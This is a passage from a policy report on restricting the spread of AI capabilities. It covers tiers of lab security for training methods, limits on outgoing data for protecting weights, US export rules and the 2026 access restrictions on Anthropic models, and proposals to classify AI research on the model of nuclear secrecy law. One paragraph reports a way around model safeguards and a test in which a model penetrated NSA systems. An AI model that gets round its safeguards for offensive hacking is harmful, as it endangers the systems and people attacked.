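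With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, Chen reads it in the training team's files, as any employee could. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary. At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and it carries a hidden marker that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on the question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive.

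By then, at least five people have spent time on a question that one chat message could have answered. In return, an attacker who breaks into every computer on the data team learns almost nothing about the recipe.

Level 3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, so a government that wants to keep methods from a rival state needs at least level 4. The most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop. Level 5 is described only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these countries' top-priority operations.

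### What developers can do now

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and many leading developers may already have reached them. Level 3 slows work noticeably, but defense contractors and companies in other sensitive industries already operate similarly.

OpenAI has adopted some of these measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the *Financial Times*, employees can access only the projects they have clearance for, a practice the company calls "information tenting". Its internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, though it is hard to tell how much research has been lost as a result.

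OpenAI used tenting for o1, limiting information about the project to approved staff, and DeepSeek still released a comparable model about four months after the preview. If DeepSeek built its model by studying OpenAI's product or through its own research, OpenAI lost much of its lead even though its secret didn't leak.

Anthropic's published measures concentrate on weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, including a rule that a second person must approve each request for access to weights. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The Level 3 standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by insiders who can obtain access to systems that handle weights.

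### What the top levels would change

At Level 4, the company restricts employees' foreign travel, reviews their papers and social media posts, and requires those with access to the most sensitive insights to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. It also bans AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. A leading developer could run its own model inside the secure network, but a smaller company that relies on another company's assistant would lose a tool that now writes much of the industry's code.

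At level 5, only people with a single country's security clearance may see the protected insights, which would shut out most foreign researchers. Staff might have to live at or next to the site. Anyone who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly hard to apply to AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas.

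A company probably can't do all this alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, proposes five grades of staff vetting as the closest a private company can get to government clearance. It leaves open whether that would be enough against the strongest states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests that stricter screening may require exceptions to employment law, for which US nuclear regulation provides a precedent.

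Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, gives two reasons why companies invest too little in security. They bear only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and companies that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the US government to help build highly secure data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. As a first step, in August 2026 the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft recommendations for securing AI data centers, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

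The strongest protection may also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* calls for leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to do so. But it says that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research first. A leader's secrets would then lack the strongest protection for much of the period when they are worth most.

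Trained models may become easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could use proven technology to build facilities with top-level security for running models today. These facilities would protect finished models, but the know-how for building the next one would be harder to protect, because the researchers who have it would still need offices, colleagues and somewhere to test their ideas.

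### Where the experts disagreed

Workshop participants largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, the danger from insiders and the need for compartments. They disagreed about soundproof rooms, shielding against stray radio signals and other advanced physical defenses. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought these were essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

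The loss of productivity was even more controversial. Supporters and critics of strict security generally agreed that it would greatly reduce productivity and that lighter measures would not stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether the insights were worth that much disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each organization, because it depends on how valuable an insight is and who is likely to want it.

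### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights

The size of a model helps to protect its weights. If a thief inside a developer's network can send out 1 megabyte a second, copying 1 terabyte of weights takes

10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds

or about 11.6 days. Security staff have that long to notice the traffic and block it. A one-page description of a method, at about 3,000 characters, gets out in a few thousandths of a second.

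| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 32 years |
| Training code, 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| One-page description | 3 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds | 3 seconds |

A stricter limit would not solve the problem. For the one-page description to take as long to send as the weights do in the example, the developer would have to limit the network to one character every five and a half minutes, which is too slow for anyone to work on.

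The limit works for weights because legitimate traffic is much smaller than the weights. A model sends its users text, and 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second at four characters each. But a researcher's ordinary message about a method is about as long as a description of the method, so no limit on traffic can block one and allow the other. Somebody who has read the description can also remember it.

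Anthropic has introduced an early version of these limits and expects them eventually to be low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove weights unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose a physical limit on the connections around the machines that hold weights. AI models would conduct research experiments outside that barrier, on a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Protecting methods would therefore depend on the outer network, the building and the staff.

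Because the draft standard limits outgoing data, large transfers between secure sites would have to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### Chips, weights and insights compared

| | Chips | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large clusters are visible from their buildings, cooling and power use | A large transfer may be noticeable, but a stolen copy is easy to hide | Very low, unless a rival's product reveals the method |
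| Number of holders | Few makers and few owners of very large clusters | Few people, if the developer restricts access | Often whole teams, plus former employees |
| Ease of copying | Very hard, because it takes an advanced factory | Easy, with an exact copy in days or less | Seconds for a short idea, weeks or more for skills |
| Recoverability after loss | Partial, since authorities can seize chips and chips wear out | Almost none, though the stolen model becomes outdated | None, because people cannot unlearn a method |
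| Cost of enforcement | Licensing, customs checks, inspections and lost sales | Secure data centers and access controls | Secure workplaces, plus limits on how researchers talk, travel and publish |

Costs are the hardest item to compare, because Nevo's figure of tens of billions is for data centers that would protect weights as well as methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe lost research productivity without estimating its size.

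Chip controls have the advantage in the other rows. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips as a measure governments could adopt. A registry of secret methods would be far harder to use, because inspectors could not tell whether someone had copied a method, and the registry itself would be worth stealing.

Chip controls also leak, through smuggling and through computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a buyer who smuggles in 10,000 chips needs another shipment to get more, whereas a rival who learns a method once can use it in every data center it owns. Each leak of know-how usually reveals only some of a developer's methods, which limits the damage, and compartmentalizing that know-how helps keep leaks partial.

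### Whether a delay is enough

Supporters of secrecy can accept most of this comparison, because the third premise only requires a useful delay. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay urging much tighter security, says developers should already have begun protecting algorithmic secrets and that securing weights properly will take years of preparation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, acknowledges that some innovations may not spread, either because a company keeps them secret or because they suit only its own combination of models, chips and software. Everyone else's progress could then slow substantially. The paper lists this as a limitation of its model and does not measure how often it happens.

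Large recipes and tacit knowledge probably leak slowly through people, but a recipe's size protects it only if the network is secure. Levels 1 to 3 are therefore most useful for protecting large engineering systems, at least against criminals. Short ideas are harder to protect at any level.

Tacit knowledge moves quickly when the people who hold it change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July Google lost Noam Shazeer, an author of the original Transformer paper, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such moves between American companies do not necessarily help a rival state directly, but they increase the number of companies it can steal the knowledge from.

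The value of compartments depends on how many people know an insight and how soon a rival would find it anyway. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance per year of leaking it to the rival, who would otherwise need six months on average to discover it. With 100 people, the average wait for a first leak is 12 months. Adding the monthly rates of leaks and discovery gives 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so the insight stays exclusive for four months on average.

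| People who know the insight | Average wait for a first leak | Average time it stays exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 100 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 5 years | 5.5 months |

Reducing the group from 500 to 100 adds 2.3 months of exclusivity. Reducing it further to 20 adds only another 1.5 months, because the rival's own research then limits how long the exclusivity lasts. On these assumptions, the easier compartmentalization measures provide most of the benefit. The strictest ones make sense mainly for insights that a rival would take years to find.

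The 1% figure is invented, and the real one would probably rise over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the number of actors who want a capability grows steadily as the cost of reproducing it falls, which makes the capability harder to contain.

Compartments can also slow the leader down. If they slow its research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year relative to a rival that does its own research. After about two years, that loss would cancel the 2.3 months gained by reducing the group to 100 people. A rival that only copies the leader would gain nothing from the slowdown, since it can't move faster than the leader.

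Edouard Harris, a supporter of tighter security, told The Washington Times (2024) that the fear of losing a lead by slowing down for security is "an illusion", because others routinely steal American work. If theft accounts for most of a rival's progress, even burdensome security could be worthwhile. But Chinese developers also do a good deal of research themselves. Against such rivals, a leader that applied level 4 or 5 security to all its methods could lose more from slower research than it gained from secrecy.

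## Controlling model weights

Model weights are a middle case between chips and know-how. They are information, so a copy works as well as the original. But a frontier model's weights are a very large file that the developer keeps on a small number of machines, which makes them easier to guard than training methods. They are also easier to define in law, because a rule can cover the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations without revealing how to build one, whereas a rule listing secret training methods would disclose them.

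The US government wrote a rule much like that in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. In 2026 it turned to controlling who may use the most capable models and when companies may release them.

### What export law can reach

US export law covers goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and exporting one may require a license. The statutory definition of technology, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), includes intangible information necessary to develop, produce or use something, so a controlled item can be a file. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

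Export controls normally exempt published information, meaning technology that the public can get and pass on without restriction. A license requirement makes a supplier get permission before serving a particular buyer, which achieves nothing if the buyer can download the same thing for free. Because of this exemption, a company may need a license to send a model's weights to one customer in China, but not to post them online for everyone, including that customer.

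### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department rule on advanced chips, added a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), later training such as fine-tuning counted toward the total, but the model's architecture and other code were not necessarily covered. The rule therefore did not control most algorithmic know-how.

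The rule required a license to send such weights to any country, but, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export them anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on chips made with American technology or equipment. Companies had to treat certain training work as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could legally go where the customer wanted them. Without this check, a foreign customer could have rented American computers, trained a model on them and taken the weights home.

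Open weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one. National Law Review notes that the threshold could therefore rise. If someone had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have become exempt. There is little point in withholding a model from a rival who can download a better one. But any developer in the world, including a Chinese one, could have loosened the American rule by publishing the weights of a large enough model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at roughly 10^25 operations, would not have been large enough.

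Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to formally rescind and replace it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also decided that the nonenforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

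Holland & Knight (2026) expects the decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot force the department to enforce the rule. It also notes that no replacement had appeared by June 5, 2026. Pillsbury still advises exporters to check their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. The May 2025 withdrawal therefore left the rule legally in effect but unenforced until at least mid-2026.

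### From files to access

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

Accounts of the reason differ. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which would give users access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* relays Senator Mark Warner's account of a controlled test in which Mythos 5 got into almost all of the National Security Agency's cyber systems within hours. Anthropic described the reported weaknesses as minor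 and also present in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The government did not publish the letter when it sent it. Such "is-informed" letters are fairly routine, and the department uses them to tell chip suppliers that they need a license to deal with particular buyers in China. This one was far broader, because it covered every foreign national. It also treated use of a model as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says this stretches technology-transfer laws to cover mere usage. Someone who asks a model a question over the internet receives an answer but not the weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department itself had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending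 in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

The government had a practical reason to control more than the weights. If the danger is that a model can break into computer systems, an attacker needs only the model's answers. Securing the weights keeps a rival from running the model on its own chips, but it doesn't limit what a customer can get the model to do through the developer's own service.

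On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The restriction had lasted 18 days. By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Ending the directive did not settle that question.

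### The executive order and the secret framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

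The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favors the largest developers, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

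Critics call the system de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its case on the order of events. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. A company that had watched a competitor lose two of its best models overnight had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of the political divide, reached the same conclusion in June.

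The order, however, invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and Just Security expected courts to stop any attempt to impose it without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

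Later reporting supports the critics. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models, say how many there were, identify the legal authority or attribute the claim to anyone. If the report is accurate, the government is deciding whether some models are released, under an order that disclaims that power and a framework that outsiders cannot read.

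### Why nobody can undo an open release

Anthropic could obey the June letter within a day because its models ran on computers it controlled or had contracts for. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot shut it off. Their copies work without any contact with the developer, even if the website hosting the file deletes it. They can also copy the weights again, or train them further to add skills or remove safeguards. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

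Rising efficiency makes this worse, because the same weights become usable on smaller machines. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Quantization, which means rounding each parameter to fewer bits, reduces the memory at some cost in quality.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
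| A 32-billion-parameter model | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |

A good consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the smaller model at 4 bits but none of the other versions. At full precision, this 32-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's outputs, came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME mathematics contest. Anyone who holds R1's weights can generate as many outputs as they like to train such a model, and no company can stop them by closing an account.

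Better post-training methods also work on old weights. A test before release therefore measures what people can do with a model at that time, which may be much less than what they can do two years later. This matters more for fixed dangers, such as help with making a weapon, than for a race between states.

### Whether weights are the best target

Weights are the easiest to guard of the kinds of information a government might restrict. Controlling weights also hinders research less than controlling methods, since researchers can still publish architectures and training techniques, as the 2025 rule allowed. Guarding weights matters because a single theft gives away the result of a whole training run.

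One objection is that rivals can train their own models or distill existing ones. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind the frontier, keeping a model's weights from them delays them by about that long. Distillation shortens the delay, and securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which requires only access to the model's answers. A government that wants to prevent it has to restrict use of the model as well. The June letter showed how damaging a crude restriction can be, though companies can also look for suspicious accounts and close them one by one.

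Controlling weights is much more useful against small groups, because a group that cannot afford to train a frontier model can get one only if somebody steals or releases it. But that protection lasts only until a developer in any country publishes an equally capable model. The 2025 rule allowed for this by using a floating threshold.

The other objection is that the 2025 rule identified dangerous models by their training compute, which the Commerce Department used as a proxy for performance, as Perkins Coie notes. The rule therefore had the same weakness that moving away from chip controls was supposed to fix. Its threshold could only be raised, while the compute needed for any given capability kept falling. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 takes about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. At tenfold a year,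 it takes 1.2 × 10^24, slightly less than Magic used in its $4 million run.

As with the European threshold, how much this matters depends on the rule's aim. A fixed threshold may continue to cover the leading developers' newest models, which a government would most want to keep from a rival state, but it will not stop any given dangerous capability from spreading.

Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by testing what a model can do. But the test covers only cyber skills, and because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether a new model will exceed it. A thief can also take the weights before they are tested, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training starts. A rule could use compute to decide which models need security and testing, and the test results to decide which ones need a license.

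Neither approach has so far covered open weights. The 2025 rule exempted them, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the unpublished framework does too, according to three people who described it to POLITICO. Open models have been less capable than the best closed ones, which makes the exemption easier to defend for now, and an American rule would not stop Chinese developers from releasing theirs. But the exemption means that the US government's review leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

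## Nuclear secrecy law and the case for classifying AI research

Export controls exempt published information, so they do not stop an American company or professor from putting a new training method online. The Atomic Energy Act does restrict publication, but only of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Under the act, a private citizen who works out how to build a nuclear bomb may not publish the design, even if no official has ever seen it. Mark and Scher (2025) see the act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research in *Governing AI R&D*, their study of how American courts might treat limits on AI.

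### Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with small changes, in the act of 1954. It covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it.

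The definition covers all data on these subjects, so information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and even if nobody has reviewed or marked it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Livermore physicists who designed a bomb from unclassified sources needed security clearances because the law made their own design secret. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified the work.

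The drafters of the 1946 act do not seem to have foreseen this reading. They added the category of Restricted Data late, after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. They let the new Atomic Energy Commission remove information from the category but not add subjects to it, so officials could not keep widening the crime. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to life in prison, and could be sentenced to death until Congress removed that penalty in 1969.

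In the early years, scientists complained that they could not tell what they were allowed to publish, and some urged the commission to list what was not restricted. The 1954 act loosened the rules, mainly because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry and companies could not build one without access to the data.

Ordinary classification works differently. Its main rules are in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints.

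| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order |
| When secrecy begins | When the information comes into existence | When an authorized official decides |
| Whose information | Anyone's | Only what the government owns or controls, or what someone produces by or for it |
| Reason required | The information concerns a listed subject | The official can describe the damage that disclosure could cause |
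| In case of significant doubt about the need | Secret until declassified | Not classified |
| Duration | Until declassified | Usually 10 to 25 years |

The order also forbids officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security, or classifying anything to restrain competition. A training method that a company develops with its own money is therefore outside the system, even if a rival state wants it, but one that it develops for the government under a defense contract could be covered. A contractor who develops something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

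### The Progressive case

Only one court has directly addressed whether the government can use the born-secret doctrine to stop publication. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, he visited weapons plants, interviewed employees with the Department of Energy's permission, and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. He had no clearance and had never seen classified weapons documents, though someone may have accidentally revealed a secret to him.

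A draft reached George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had for years challenged graduate students to produce a workable design. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the department. Officials told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data. The editors said they would print it anyway, and the government sued. On March 9, 1979, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, and later that month he issued an injunction barring publication while the case continued.

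The government argued that the information had been secret from its creation, so it did not matter that Morland had worked it out independently. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government argued that Morland's article would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get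 hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner, but it did not claim that the harm would be immediate. Warren accepted that this met the test, because a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would also end the right to publish.

The injunction lasted about six months, while the secret came out in pieces. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapon designs on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Scientists at Argonne wrote to a senator that the government's statements in court had confirmed that Morland was largely right, something nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The department classified their letter, and a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected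 information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to another senator. The department classified that letter too, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on September 16. The government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

No appeals court had ruled by then, so it remains undecided whether the government may suppress private work based on public sources. Mark and Scher note that Warren's decision does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the issue. Prosecutions have not settled it either, because they are rare, partly since a trial can reveal more secrets, and because prosecutors usually rely on the Espionage Act even when the leaked documents contain Restricted Data.

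Six months is a short time to protect a weapon design, but Cottier guessed that someone would need only about that long to rediscover GPT-3's central insight. A lawsuit that failed in the same way could therefore still protect an AI method for much of the time before rivals rediscovered it. But by suing, the government also revealed that it thought Morland's design was worth suppressing. Suing over a training method would tell rivals that the method works, and o1 showed how much that knowledge can help them.

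### The case for an AI equivalent

Mark and Scher do not argue that classifying AI research should take priority over other measures, but they consider it a sound way to restrict dangerous AI. The case for it has four steps:

1. Some AI research could lead to harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons.
2. Private companies produce most of this research.
3. Ordinary classification cannot reach what they produce.
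4. Congress could pass a statute that does.

In 1940 physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of the papers reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Although the basic physics was already public, withholding this one result may have changed the course of the German program. But the secrecy would have gained nothing if the Germans had measured graphite correctly.

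In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the capabilities of the most powerful AI models to digital nuclear weapons, according to the Russian news report *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (SecurityLab, 2026). Senator Warner's account of the Mythos 5 test gives the comparison some support, but both men were talking about finished models. A bomb design describes a weapon, whereas an efficiency method makes every model cheaper to train, dangerous or not. An efficiency method leads to harm only if someone combines it with chips, data and months of work, and then misuses the resulting model. So the comparison is stronger for model weights, and for methods of training specific dangerous skills, than for general efficiency methods.

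The ATOMIC Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would have Energy Department laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear risks, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). If a model generated Restricted Data, that would count as an "AI nuclear incident". The bill would apply this existing nuclear secrecy category to what models produce, but it would not classify research on how to build them.

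Companies produce most of the secrets that matter in AI, whereas the government had produced most of what the Atomic Energy Act made secret in 1946, and it went on to run the weapons program. AI companies put their methods into commercial products, compete for each other's staff and employ many foreigners who could not get a security clearance. A born-secret law would therefore disrupt AI much more than the 1946 law disrupted bomb design. Leading companies already hide many of their best methods, so the law would change less than it might seem to. It would add criminal penalties, staff vetting and power over people who want to publish.

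**The limits of ordinary classification.** The executive order does not let officials classify a private company's independent research. The government could bring the research under its ordinary classification powers by commissioning it or running the project itself. A new statute is necessary only to classify the work of developers who remain independent.

Congress could pass a statute classifying AI research only if the Constitution allowed it and the research it covered could be defined. Even then, the statute might achieve little without control over the chips needed to use the research.

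### Chips as fissile material

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicized reports of anyone else having them. Secrecy may have helped limit their spread, but much of the basic physics was public before the wartime bomb project began. The Livermore experiment also suggested that competent outsiders could produce a credible bomb design, though they would have found it much harder to get plutonium.

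The United States has restricted both nuclear information and nuclear materials since 1946, so nobody can say how much secrecy alone would have achieved. If anything, this history supports using secrecy alongside chip controls rather than in place of them.

Chips are also harder to control than fissile material. Companies sell them in large numbers for ordinary business, and the owner of a cluster can reuse it for many training runs. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires, while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

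Supporters of classification can use this last difference in their favor. If a stream of discoveries cut the plutonium needed for a bomb by two-thirds every year, governments would guard those discoveries very closely. But each leaked discovery would also make the rest easier to use, because more people would already have enough plutonium. Mark and Scher recognize that AI has lower physical barriers than nuclear weapons, so they expect enforcement to be extremely difficult. They also cite Jack Teixeira, who leaked secret American documents that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023, as evidence that the internet makes classification harder to enforce.

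### Defining the category in advance

A born-secret law works only if people can tell whether it covers their work before an official reviews it. That was fairly easy for atomic weapons, because an atomic weapon is a particular kind of device. The harder cases involved civilian uses. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer who gave evidence for *The Progressive*, had long tried to get part of the hydrogen bomb's physics declassified because it was important for civilian fusion research.

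Nearly all research on AI efficiency can serve both harmful and beneficial uses. A technique that halves the cost of training a model for cyberattacks will usually halve the cost of training one for medical research too, so if Congress classified the technique by name, it would restrict both.

A law modeled closely on the 1946 act would also cover information that is already public. The law might make it a crime for Americans to discuss methods that everybody else can read about, including those DeepSeek has published. Congress could exempt published methods, but then the law would cover only discoveries that nobody has made yet, and Congress would have to describe them without knowing what they were.

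If Congress restricted every new method that at least halves the compute needed to train a model, researchers often could not know whether an idea was covered when they first had it. Sparse attention, for example, looked useless in small experiments. Someone would have to test such a method at a much larger scale to learn whether the law applied, and by then many people might have seen it.

The threshold would also miss gradual progress. If eight methods each made training 10% more efficient and their gains multiplied, together they would make it

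1.1^8 ≈ 2.14

times as efficient, but none of them would meet the test alone. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have escaped it too.

Existing secrecy rules offer two partial solutions. Under the 2009 order, officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals something the separate items do not. A complete training recipe might therefore be secret even if most of its ingredients were not. The Energy Department has also left research on many new isotope-separation methods unclassified until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. An AI law could similarly apply only after a method has produced a large gain in a frontier-scale test. Researchers would then know when the law applied to them, but somebody might publish a promising method after small experiments, before the law covered it.

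### Free speech and the need for Congress

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the algorithms used to train and run models as speech, because people write them, read them and use them to exchange ideas. They expect less protection for weights, which are instructions to a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. These predictions rest mostly on disputes over other software, including encryption, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Academic papers have a stronger claim to protection than code, while research that a company does for its own products may have a weaker one. If this analysis is right, papers and algorithms have more legal protection than weights and are also harder to contain.

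Classifying a paper would not by itself stop an outsider from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers from publishing them. To block a paper on efficient training, the government would probably have to meet the same test and show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The damage might well be irreparable, since nobody can recall a published method, but it would be hard to call it direct or immediate.

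Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The *Progressive* decision helps the government most, because Warren accepted an increased risk of proliferation as grounds for restraint without requiring an immediate danger. But nobody in that case disputed what a hydrogen bomb could do. For an AI method, the government would have to prove both that the method makes a dangerous model much easier to build and that the model could cause a catastrophe.

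A system for approving model releases would be easier to defend. Courts can accept a license requirement that affects speech if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify each refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban conflict-resolution training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think courts could use similar reasoning to uphold limits on models that would help people make biological weapons.

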